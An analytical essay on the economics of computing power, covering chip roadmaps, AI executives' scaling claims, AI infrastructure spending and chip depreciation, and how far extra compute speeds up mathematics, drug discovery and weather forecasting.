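A new generation of chips needs new printing machines, chemicals, measuring tools and design software, mostly from different companies. Each supplier's investment is wasted if the others are late. Suppose a toolmaker must spend $200 million on a machine that will earn $500 million if nine other suppliers are ready on time, and nothing otherwise. The investment is profitable on average only if the chance that all nine are ready is above 40%. If each supplier has a 90% chance of being on time, the chance that all nine are is 39%. If a shared timetable raises each supplier's chance to 95%, the chance for all nine rises to 63%.

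The US Semiconductor Industry Association began publishing a roadmap for chip manufacturing in the early 1990s. By the end of the decade, European, Japanese, Korean and Taiwanese companies were helping to write an international version. The roadmap looked about 15 years ahead and listed what each part of the manufacturing process would have to achieve. Its tables used red for targets that nobody yet knew how to meet, so suppliers and university researchers could see where to work.

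Software firms planned around the same trend. In *AI Tour Keynote* (2025), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, recalls that Bill Gates used to show colleagues the trends for processors and memory every year and tell them to fill the new capacity with software. In an earlier speech, also titled *AI Tour Keynote* (2024), Nadella says that by 1991 Moore's law had made it clear that Intel's kind of processor would take over servers as well as personal computers, which happened within five years. If speed doubles every 18 months, the figure he gives, a processor becomes ten times as fast in five years. A company could therefore start writing server software for PC chips before those chips were fast enough to run it well. Nadella told this story three decades later, so the forecast may look easier than it was.

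### How far was the prophecy self-fulfilling?

The roadmap did influence what companies built. Its 1994 edition scheduled a new generation of chips every three years, but manufacturers tried to beat the schedule and one another, and by the late 1990s they were moving to a new generation every two years. The industry also kept hiring more researchers. Bloom and colleagues estimate that sustaining Moore's law took 18 times as many in 2014 as in the early 1970s, which suggests that companies treated the doubling as a target and spent whatever was needed to meet it.

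But expectations can't have been the whole cause of the growth. Moore drew his 1965 trend from chips made before anyone had a predicted trend to aim for. The later slowdown is stronger evidence. If shared belief were enough, growth should have continued for as long as companies believed in it. But by Hennessy and Patterson's account, growth in transistor counts began to slow around 2000, while in 2001 the industry's roadmaps still predicted several more generations on schedule.

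Clock speed gives a cleaner comparison, because the same companies were planning for faster clocks and higher transistor counts at the same time. Intel expected its Pentium 4 design to reach 10 billion ticks per second. Heat stopped it at 3.8 billion, while transistor counts kept rising. Coordination helped only where engineers still had ways to improve the chip.

Rising costs then weakened the coordination, because the prophecy depended on companies that could afford to act on it. Leading factories and the machines that print the circuits become more expensive with each generation. More than twenty companies made the most advanced chips in the early 2000s, but only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still did by about 2020. Intel had planned to introduce its 10-nanometre generation in 2016 but did not ship it in volume until 2019. The last edition of the international roadmap came out in 2016.

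### The Lisp machine makers

Companies that built alternatives to general-purpose hardware could fail, as the first makers of AI computers did. In the early 1980s most American AI researchers wrote programs in Lisp, the language McCarthy had invented. Lisp lets a program handle numbers, words and lists without declaring in advance which is which, so the computer has to check the type of each item as the program runs. Ordinary processors needed extra instructions for these checks. Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., two companies that grew out of MIT's AI laboratory, built computers that stored a few extra bits with each item to mark its type, and checked those bits while doing the arithmetic. A machine could cost around $100,000. Many buyers used the machines to write expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgement with hand-written rules.

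The advantage was real but temporary. If a specialised machine is a times as fast as a general one of the same price, and the speed of general machines grows by a factor of g a year while that of the specialised ones grows by h, the lead disappears after

years = ln a / ln(g/h)

Ordinary processors got 60% faster each year in the 1980s. At that rate, a company whose specialized machines are three times as fast loses its lead in 2.3 years if it doesn't improve them, and in 4.5 years if it makes them 25% faster each year. Symbolics introduced its 3600 model in 1983 and took about five years to bring out a successor built around a single chip. In that time, ordinary processors became about ten times as fast.

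The specialists could not keep up because they sold so few machines. Customers had bought perhaps 7,000 Lisp machines of all makes by 1988. A $50 million chip design spread over that many sales costs about $7,000 per machine, while a maker of PC processors could spread the same sum over millions. By 1987 engineers could buy a workstation from Sun Microsystems for much less and run Lisp on it with software from companies such as Lucid. The market for Lisp machines collapsed that year, and Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt. Symbolics went bankrupt in the early 1990s.

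Expert systems were expensive to maintain and disappointed many customers, which would have hurt Lisp machine sales even without cheaper general-purpose hardware. But buyers who still wanted Lisp moved to workstations, so Lisp machine makers would probably have lost most of their business even if demand for AI had held up.

General-purpose processors have so far not overtaken AI chips. Hennessy and Patterson reported in 2018 that single-core performance was growing by 3% a year. At that rate, a processor would take 37 years to catch up with a chip three times as fast. Nvidia also sells enough chips to pay for a new design every year or two. The risk of obsolescence has moved from companies that design specialised hardware to companies that own last year's chips.

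### Altman's version of the law

In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, extended Moore's Law from chips to the whole economy. He argued that AI would do more and more of the work that makes goods expensive, and asked readers to imagine housing, education, food and clothing halving in price every two years for decades. Because the gains would go to owners of companies and land, he proposed taxing both at 2.5% of their value each year and dividing the money among all American adults.

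Free labour alone cannot produce that trend. If labour makes up 60% of a product's cost, making it free can cut the price to no less than 40% of the original. Altman counts labour through the whole supply chain, including mining the materials and building the machines. Even if that raises labour's share to 90%, the price falls only tenfold, and a price that halves every two years falls that far in under seven years. Twenty years at that pace would require a thousandfold fall, so land, energy and materials would have to become almost free as well.

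By 2025, Altman's comparison was about the price of AI itself. He makes three claims in "Three Observations", a blog post from February of that year (Altman, 2025).

1. A model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it.
2. The cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, compared with a doubling every 18 months under Moore's law.
3. The value of each further step in intelligence grows faster than exponentially, so he sees no reason for exponential growth in investment to stop soon.

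The claim about cost roughly matches studies that track the cheapest model able to reach a given score, but his example overstates the fall. He says the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. OpenAI launched the two models at $30 and $5 per million input tokens, a sixfold fall. A figure near 150 fits GPT-4o mini, a smaller and weaker model priced at 1/200 of GPT-4's rate for input and 1/100 for output.

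The case for investment depends on the claim about value. If intelligence is the logarithm of resources, each equal gain in intelligence costs ten times as much as the one before. The value of AI must also rise tenfold with each gain to keep the return on each dollar constant. If value rises only threefold, revenue still grows but the return on each dollar falls by 70%. Altman supports the cost claim with prices but does not measure value, which is the hardest of the three to measure and the one investors most need to know.

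Altman also has the most to gain if they believe it, because OpenAI can't pay for its plans out of revenue. His September 2025 post "Abundant Intelligence" set the goal of a factory that would produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. He called more compute the key to more revenue and promised news about financing. The factory would produce 52 gigawatts a year, about 27 times OpenAI's total capacity in 2025.

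### Nadella's scaling laws

Nadella has repeatedly compared AI scaling to Moore's law. CRN's *Microsoft Build 2024* (2024) reports that he told Microsoft's developer conference in May 2024 that scaling laws were driving AI as Moore's law had driven the information revolution. In *Ignite Keynote* that November, Nadella (2024) said performance had doubled every 18 months under Moore's law and was now doubling about every six months with AI. In January 2025 he called scaling laws "Moore's Law at work again".

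Unlike Moore's law, a scaling law doesn't include a timeline. Nadella's six-month doubling is close to the growth rate of training compute, and it continues only while someone keeps buying more compute. Customers who waited under Moore's law got a better computer for the same price, but an AI developer who waits with a fixed budget gains only from improvements in chips and algorithms.

Nadella told the November audience that scaling laws, like Moore's Law, are empirical observations and not physical laws, and that some scepticism about them was healthy. He also said in January that they were getting harder to follow as models and data grew, and pointed to extra compute at inference as a second way to scale.

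Microsoft profits from either kind of scaling, because it rents out the computers. In the January speech, Nadella predicted that people would come to link a country's economic growth to how many tokens it gets per dollar and per watt. He concluded that infrastructure had to be the highest priority, and announced a $3 billion expansion of Microsoft's cloud computing in India.

### Huang's case that Moore's law is over

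Jensen Huang of Nvidia takes the opposite view. *Quote of the day by Jensen Huang* (Wilson, 2026) presents his remark that "Moore's law is dead" alongside the rising price of graphics cards. Huang had made the same claim in September 2022, when reporters asked why Nvidia's new cards cost so much. Pat Gelsinger, then head of Intel, said that month that the law was alive. Intel was trying to win customers for its factories, so Gelsinger needed buyers to believe that better manufacturing would keep producing better chips. Nvidia sells designs and owns no factories, so it gains if buyers believe that progress now comes from design.

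Huang repeated the claim at Nvidia's conference in Berlin on 21 October 2026. According to a short Chinese news report, Sina's *英伟达黄仁勋：人工智能正在推动人类历史上规模最为庞大的基础设施建设* (2026), he said Moore's law had largely run its course, so engineers now had to design chips, systems, software and algorithms together. Nvidia calls this "extreme co-design", and *NVIDIA at GTC October* (2025) lists it as the company's way to make tokens cheaper. Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform combines seven kinds of chip in five kinds of rack, which Huang called "one giant system" in a speech reported by IT-Online's *AI extends its vertical reach* (2026).

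The evidence mostly supports him on the engineering, since design changes gave Nvidia's chips much of their speed. Fast links between chips also matter more as models become too large for a single chip. But this doesn't mean that one company should design everything. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and software engineers can improve the performance of hardware they did not design.

Nvidia benefits commercially from selling racks, links and software together, because a customer who wants to switch to another maker has to replace all of them rather than just a chip. Jon Peddie Research (2026), which follows the graphics industry, expects purchases made now to bind data centre operators for the rest of the decade.

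### Does OpenAI's revenue follow its compute?

In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (January 2026), OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, published figures to support the claim that revenue depends on compute. She measures compute by the electric power it draws and revenue by its annual rate.

| Year | Compute | Annualised revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion | $10 billion |
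| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 GW | over $20 billion | over $10.5 billion |

Friar concludes from this striking match that more compute would have brought in customers and revenue faster. That is true if OpenAI was turning customers away or limiting how much they could use. But revenue growth could also have driven the growth in compute, since a company that earns three times as much can rent three times as much compute. Better models could also have caused both, by attracting customers and persuading investors to pay for more capacity. Three data points are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

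Power is also an imperfect measure of compute. If OpenAI's chips became more energy-efficient at the usual 28% a year, its computing speed grew about 15.6-fold over the two years while revenue grew tenfold, so revenue per unit of computing fell by about a third. Much of the compute was also not used to serve customers. Denain and Wu put OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024 at $5 billion, not far below its annualised revenue at the time.

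A better test would use months when capacity arrived earlier or later than planned for reasons unrelated to demand, such as a construction delay. If compute limits revenue, sales should jump soon after new chips start working. Friar writes that capacity sometimes runs ahead of usage and sometimes behind it, so compute cannot always have been the limit.

Her follow-up in July, OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), weakens the link further. It reports that one of the company's models helped cut the cost of serving customers by 20%, which lets the same budget serve 25% more. The post is also more cautious than the goal of a gigawatt a week. It says that OpenAI does not aim to build the most infrastructure, and that it uses technical and commercial milestones to help decide when projects go ahead.

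OpenAI had reasons to publish such figures. Neowin's *OpenAI CFO defends spending* described the January post as an attempt to reassure investors. That same week, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the company's loss would more than double in 2026, to $17 billion.

### Is the spending running ahead of demand?

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital expenditure of about $725 billion for 2026, up 77% on the year before, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia receives a large part of such spending, and in March Huang forecast orders of a trillion dollars. Reports differ on what that figure covers. The Associated Press story on WTOP describes a $1 trillion backlog of undelivered orders by the end of the year, while IT-Online describes at least $1 trillion of revenue from 2025 through 2027.

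A trillion dollars is a less dramatic claim if it means revenue over three years than if it means undelivered orders. Nvidia took in $216 billion in its latest financial year, and analysts expected more than $330 billion in the next. To reach a trillion, it would then need about $454 billion in the third year, which is growth of 38%. A trillion dollars of undelivered orders would equal three years of sales at $330 billion a year. Huang also said he believed that demand for computing had risen a millionfold in a few years. Sales of AI computing power rose roughly 38-fold from 2022 to 2025 on Epoch AI's growth rates, so buyers cannot have paid for most of that increase.

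Sceptics object that companies are committing money long before customers have shown that they will pay. By November 2025 OpenAI had committed roughly $1.4 trillion to build 30 gigawatts of capacity, according to Fortune (2025), which was more than a hundred times its yearly revenue of about $13 billion. Most firms in McKinsey's August survey still reported no effect of AI on their profits, so the end customers may not keep increasing their budgets.

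Nvidia also finances some of its own demand. KSAT's *Nvidia CEO encourages Europe's lagging AI sector* (2026) reports that Nvidia invested $10 billion in European startups and partners in a year. Nscale, a data centre developer that Nvidia backs, is adopting its newest designs, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia CEO Huang pitches Europe to adopt AI in all industries* (2026). If a supplier invests $1 billion in a customer that spends it on the supplier's chips, the supplier reports $1 billion of sales without receiving any outside money.

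The defenders' best evidence is revenue growth. Altman said in November 2025 that OpenAI's commitments ran over about eight years, which averages $175 billion a year. If annual revenue tripled in both 2026 and 2027, it would grow from $20 billion to $180 billion, just above that average. Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that the annual rate was already close to $70 billion. If that is right, OpenAI is ahead of that pace, although its revenue also has to cover staff and other expenses.

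Defenders also point to shortages. Nvidia has often said that its suppliers limit its growth, and in Berlin it announced plans with one of them, Amkor, to quadruple the available chip packaging by the end of 2028. Before Huang's speech, Jeannette zu Fürstenberg of General Catalyst, an investment firm that invests in AI companies, told reporters, "The big bottleneck is compute." Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity.

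A shortage is good evidence that the chips installed so far have users, but weaker evidence that the chips ordered for 2028 will, because some of today's buyers are spending investors' money and would buy less if it ran out. Investors were already less sure in October 2026, when an index of semiconductor shares had just had its longest losing streak since 2008. Falling share prices make it more expensive to raise money for the next data centre, though they don't show that customers have stopped buying.

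### How long does an AI chip last?

A company that buys a chip does not subtract the whole price from that year's profit. It spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the chip, which accountants call depreciation. The simplest method charges the same amount every year:

yearly charge = (purchase price − expected resale value) / years of use

Suppose a company spends $100 billion on chips with no resale value, and they earn $30 billion a year after electricity and staff.

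| Assumed lifetime | Yearly charge | Reported yearly profit | Value in the accounts after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $33.3 billion | −$3.3 billion | 0 |
| 4 years | $25 billion | $5 billion | $25 billion |
| 5 years | $20 billion | $10 billion | $40 billion |
| 6 years | $16.7 billion | $13.3 billion | $50 billion |

The company has paid and earned the same amounts of cash in every row. But if it assumes the chips will last six years and has to scrap them after three, it must report the remaining $50 billion as a loss at once.

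Large technology companies disagree about how long servers stay useful. Meta raised its estimate for most servers to five and a half years in January 2025, which lowered that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion. In the same month, Amazon cut its estimate for some servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing faster. The investor Michael Burry, known for betting against the US housing market before 2008, argued in November 2025 that AI chips are useful for only two to three years. He estimated that the largest buyers would understate their depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, replied that Nvidia chips shipped about six years earlier were still in full use.

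Both can be right, because a chip may work for six years and earn most of its money in three. If rents follow the price of computing, they fall by about a third a year. Suppose the $100 billion of chips earn $40 billion in the first year and a third less each year after that.

| Year | Earnings | Profit with a six-year lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40.0 billion | $23.3 billion |
| 2 | $26.8 billion | $10.2 billion |
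| 3 | $18.0 billion | $1.4 billion |
| 4 | $12.1 billion | −$4.6 billion |
| 5 | $8.1 billion | −$8.5 billion |
| 6 | $5.4 billion | −$11.2 billion |

The chips earn 77% of their total in their first three years, but the accounts charge only half their cost in that time. The company should still run them in year six, since they bring in more than they cost to operate. As long as it buys more chips each year than the last, the profits on new chips hide the losses on old ones. If its purchases level off, reported profit falls even if demand hasn't changed.

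If chips and servers made up 60% of the $725 billion, assuming they last six years instead of three would lower the yearly depreciation charge for the 2026 purchases alone by about $73 billion. The assumed lifespan also determines whether OpenAI's revenue per gigawatt would cover the yearly cost of the capacity it plans. That capacity costs about $47 billion per gigawatt, and OpenAI's 2025 revenue was about $10.5 billion per gigawatt. Spread over six years, the cost is $7.8 billion a year, but over four it is $11.7 billion, which is more than the revenue. This calculation assumes that buildings wear out as fast as chips. OpenAI also rents much of its capacity, but the owners have to recover the same costs from the rent.

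### Dearer memory and old chips that held their price

Memory prices did not fall as expected in 2026. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which takes up about three times as much factory capacity per bit as ordinary memory. As manufacturers switched production to it, they made less memory for PCs and phones. Micron announced in December 2025 that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand so that it could supply faster-growing customers. In January 2026, the research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary memory would rise by more than half in one quarter.

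The memory shortage shows that buyers get cheaper computing only when supply keeps up with demand, and projections of price-performance usually assume that it will. The shortage is not a sign that the technology has stopped improving. Memory has always gone through shortages and gluts, because a new factory takes years to build and several makers often finish theirs at the same time. A business that planned in 2025 for cheaper servers in 2026 could have underestimated its costs even if it correctly predicted the next generation of chips.

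Rents for older chips followed the same pattern. Amazon cut the price of renting Nvidia's H100 by more than 40% in June 2025, roughly as expected given the falling cost of computing. In January 2026 it raised the price of reserved blocks of the H200, a later version of the same design, by about 15%. Older chips already have their memory and a place in a data centre, so they become more valuable when new chips are hard to get.

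Higher rents support Kress's side of the depreciation dispute, but only while the shortage lasts. They also conflict with the promise of ever cheaper computing. If the cost of AI keeps falling tenfold a year, as Altman expects, and better chips supply part of that fall, the chips that companies bought in 2026 will lose value quickly. They can hold their value for six years only if computing gets cheaper much more slowly than buyers expect. A company that forecasts both rapidly falling prices for its customers and a long life for its hardware needs software to provide nearly all of the savings, and to run as well on old chips as on new ones.

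## Does more computing power speed up science?

More computing power speeds up the computational parts of science, but a whole field moves faster only if a shortage of computing power was slowing it down. In the best-measured cases, steady improvement required exponential growth in computing power. AI can now solve some open problems in mathematics within hours, while experiments, clinical trials and expert checking remain slow.

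### Compute and results in five fields

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected decades of records on computer chess, computer Go, weather forecasting, protein-structure prediction and oil exploration. Most economists measure computing by what firms spend on it. Thompson and his co-authors instead counted the work the machines could do, such as operations per second or chess positions examined per second. For each field they fitted a straight line:

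performance = a + b × log₁₀(computing power)

Here b is the gain from ten times more computing power. The table also gives the share of the variation in performance that the line explains.

| Field | Gain from ten times more computing power | Variation explained | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go programs | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| US temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | error smaller by 0.30 to 0.36 °F | 73% to 94% | 18 to 22 |
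| Protein-structure prediction | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| BP's exploratory offshore wells | success rate 43 percentage points higher | 85% | 33 |

Elo is a rating of playing strength. A player rated 242 Elo points above an opponent can expect to score about 80% of the game points when they play each other.

Each further gain of the same size takes several times as much computing power as the one before. If chess players have ten possible moves each turn, a program that looks four turns ahead must consider 10,000 positions, and one that looks six ahead must consider a million. Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes, and halving the size of the boxes in all three dimensions takes eight times as much computation. The European weather centre, ECMWF, cut the width of its boxes from 210 kilometres in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016. Forecasters would like to reach 1 kilometre with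 more detailed physics, which would take about 2,000 times as much computing power.

### Three-day forecasts, worked through

In 1972 the US weather agency, NOAA, was wrong by an average of 5.8 °F when it predicted high and low temperatures three days ahead. By 2017 its average error was 3.0 °F. The fitted line for these forecasts is

error = 5.00 − 0.33 × log₁₀(billions of operations per second)

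NOAA's computing power grew about 51% a year, which adds 0.18 to the logarithm each year.

1. Over 45 years the logarithm rose by 45 × 0.18 = 8.1, so computing power grew about 126-million-fold.
2. The line therefore gives a fall in the error of 0.33 × 8.1, or 2.7 °F.
3. The error actually fell by 2.8 °F.

Removing one more degree would take about 1,070 times as much computing power. NOAA would have it in 17 years if growth continued at 51% a year. If the agency instead added its starting amount of computing power every year, it would need more than a thousand years.

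### How much of the credit belongs to compute?

Thompson and colleagues conclude that computing power explains 49% to 94% of the improvement in these fields. But those percentages measure how closely the data follow a fitted line, so they also include the effects of anything else that improved at the same time, such as satellites, weather equations and algorithms. Thompson and colleagues partly concede this by counting the algorithm changes needed to use the extra power as part of computing power's contribution.

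The argument that compute causes the gains is based on experiments by the people who run these systems. NOAA, for example, can take a calculation that normally has to finish in one hour and let it run for two, which shows whether a machine twice as fast would give a better forecast. Such tests are good evidence that more compute helps, but they don't show how much of the past improvement would have happened without it.

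Chess suggests that the method underestimates the contribution of algorithms. The paper cites a test showing that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 PC, several years before Deep Blue did so with far more hardware. That is hard to reconcile with an analysis in which everything except compute accounts for 12% of the variation. The slope of the line looks more reliable, since Deep Blue's designers independently estimated that a tenfold increase in speed adds about 200 Elo points.

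The results for oil and proteins are weaker. BP's computing power rose 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, which by the fitted line would add 228 percentage points to its drilling success rate. Because that rate cannot exceed 100%, the estimate makes sense only alongside a second one, that drilling success at a fixed level of computing power fell 14 percentage points a year as the easy sites ran out. For proteins, Thompson's team reviewed about 200 papers and found usable figures on computing power for only five systems.

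### What $300 buys on an open problem

Mathematicians need no laboratory, so extra compute should help them more directly than it helps most scientists. AI companies announced several solutions to open problems in 2026, but Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, complain that the announcements often left out failures and costs. They designed a test that records both. Bloom runs a catalogue of problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and he chose 68 that he considered especially difficult and interesting from the 652 still unsolved in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours.

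OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The solutions cost $218 and $247 and took 15 and 16 hours. Four other models solved none. Epoch AI then made more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups, which brought the total solved to five. All the attempts cost more than $220,000 in total.

The first run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solved problem. Across all attempts, the cost was at least $44,000 per solved problem, so eleven times as much money produced two and a half times as many solutions. This resembles the diminishing returns in chess and weather forecasting, but Epoch AI did not vary the budget systematically, and two totals are too few to establish a curve.

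Nearly all the money went on failed attempts. The successful ones cost between $47 and $1,384 each, and together no more than about $5,400, or 2.5% of the total. The failures included 172 attempts on problems that Astra never solved. Yet Astra solved one problem in all six of its attempts, for at most $271 each, while the other four models each failed on it with a $300 budget. At these budgets, a better model seems to matter more than extra attempts with the same one, so compute may contribute mainly through training.

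The test may also understate the models' ability, because they have to translate each proof into Lean. An earlier AI solution to an Erdős problem took 18 pages as an ordinary proof but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because nobody had yet formalised a result the proof relied on.

The scores were soon out of date. Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in a single release by OpenAI.

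### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model and covering 372 groups of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much compute as about three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro, its subscription for heavy users, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

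If each group settles one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of the problems. If it also spent three hours on each failure, the whole effort took 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours per published result. The true success rate could be higher, because OpenAI published only results it considered significant, or lower, because some proofs may be wrong.

The three-hour average also leaves out some of the hardest work. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI used a different procedure for a result on the Riemann zeta function and for a special case of the Hodge conjecture. In September, the company had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and carries a $1 million prize. The work took 88 hours, plus 17 to formalise and verify, according to Mint's *Why are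 mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

The number of hours a model runs is a poor measure of cost, because a company can run many copies at once. Two mathematicians who were working on Navier–Stokes allege that OpenAI used their ideas and then spent about $15 million on computing. OpenAI denies the allegations, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's estimate that the tokens needed to find ten solutions announced in August would cost roughly $2,000 in total. Neither figure includes the cost of training the model.

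Mathematicians have confirmed only part of the October release. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

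### Proofs arrive faster than people can check them

A Lean proof greatly reduces the work of checking, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not match the argument in the company's paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, rests on sound mathematics. It has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

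Experts would need a long time to read all 719 manuscripts that remained after the withdrawals. In another test of AI mathematics that Adamczewski and Bloom describe, 30 referees reviewed 39 AI-written proofs, with two or three referees for each. At that ratio, the 719 manuscripts would need about 550 referees. Some of the manuscripts are also badly written. A mathematician told a colleague that one paper "would have gone straight into the bin" if he had received it as a journal editor.

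In August 2026, 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged some use of AI, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math* (2026). If AI learns to formalise proofs cheaply, computers could do most of the error checking. People would still have to judge whether a result is new and important, and understand it well enough to build on it. Until they do, it will be unclear how much faster mathematics is advancing.

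### Protein structures and new drugs

In most sciences, researchers also have to wait for things to happen outside the computer. Faster computers don't make cells divide faster, and a trial that measures five-year survival still takes at least five years.

Protein-structure prediction shows how much computing can speed up one step of research. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a shape, which affects which drugs can bind to it. Measuring one structure in a laboratory can take months or years. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many structures with an accuracy close to that of laboratory measurements, and by 2022 the company and its partners had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. AlphaFold learned from roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had already spent about five decades measuring.

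Drug developers still have to find a molecule that affects the protein, test it in animals and then run several rounds of human trials. If one step takes up a share f of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, including one year to find a protein's structure. Even if that step became instant, development would still take 11 years, making it only about 9% faster.

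Insilico Medicine, for example, used AI to choose the target and design the molecule for the lung drug rentosertib, and had a candidate for further testing after about 18 months. The first results from a trial in patients came more than three years later. That trial lasted 12 weeks and involved 71 people, and larger trials still had to follow.

Computing can help more by reducing the number of experiments needed. Oil companies once found oil with 30% to 35% of their wells, but three-dimensional seismic modelling raised the rate to about 70%, according to figures that Thompson and colleagues cite. A company therefore drills about 1.4 wells for each success instead of about three, although each well takes as long as before. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. If better predictions doubled that share, companies would need to test half as many candidates for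 each approved drug. Predicting a protein's structure is unlikely to achieve this alone, because drugs often fail for reasons the structure doesn't reveal, such as side effects or a target that doesn't matter in the disease.

### Why simulations gain less from AI chips

Scientists who simulate physical systems also benefit less from recent hardware than AI developers do, because many simulations depend on the speed of 64-bit arithmetic. At the rates Del Sozzo and colleagues measured for Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, speed increases about 127-fold in ten years for 16-bit arithmetic but only 6-fold to 29-fold for 64-bit arithmetic.

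Simulations need the extra digits because they add many small changes to large quantities. Near 300, the standard 16-bit format can represent only multiples of 0.25. If a simulated temperature of 300 kelvin should rise by 0.1 in each step, the computer rounds the result back to 300, so the temperature never changes. With 64-bit numbers, the gap between neighbouring values near 300 is less than a trillionth. AI companies buy most of the chips and can tolerate coarser rounding, so Nvidia has a commercial reason to prioritize low-precision circuits.

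A tenfold gain in computing power reduces weather forecasting error by about a third of a degree. With a fixed number of chips, that gain would take 7 to 13 years at the growth rates for 64-bit speed, compared with 5.6 years at NOAA's historical growth rate. To keep up the old pace, an agency would have to buy more chips.

Programmers can avoid part of this slowdown. ECMWF switched most of its forecasting calculations to 32-bit numbers in 2021 after confirming that the forecasts stayed as good. Software can also combine several low-precision multiplications to produce one 64-bit result. This works best for programs that mainly multiply large grids of numbers. Many simulations spend more time moving data, so they depend more on memory bandwidth, which has also grown slowly.

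### Weather models that learn from past weather

A more radical solution is to replace the simulation with an AI model. DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, was trained on about four decades of global weather records. It produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one AI chip. It was more accurate than ECMWF's best single forecast on about 90% of the measures DeepMind tested. ECMWF began running its own AI model alongside its physical one in February 2025.

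NOAA followed in December 2025 with an AI model that it says needs about 0.3% of the computing used by its conventional global model. At the historical rate, NOAA's computing power would take about 14 years to grow enough to match that reduction of more than 300-fold. AI models can also use low-precision arithmetic, so they benefit from the faster improvement in AI chips.

Weather forecasting still needs physical simulation. GraphCast learned from records in which a physical model had filled the gaps between observations, and AI forecasts usually start from an estimate of current conditions that a physical model helped to produce. The first version of NOAA's AI model was also worse than the conventional one at predicting the strength of hurricanes. Climate scientists face a harder problem, because they need to predict conditions warmer than any in the records an AI model could learn from.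 They still rely mainly on physical simulations, which use the kind of arithmetic for which hardware has improved more slowly.
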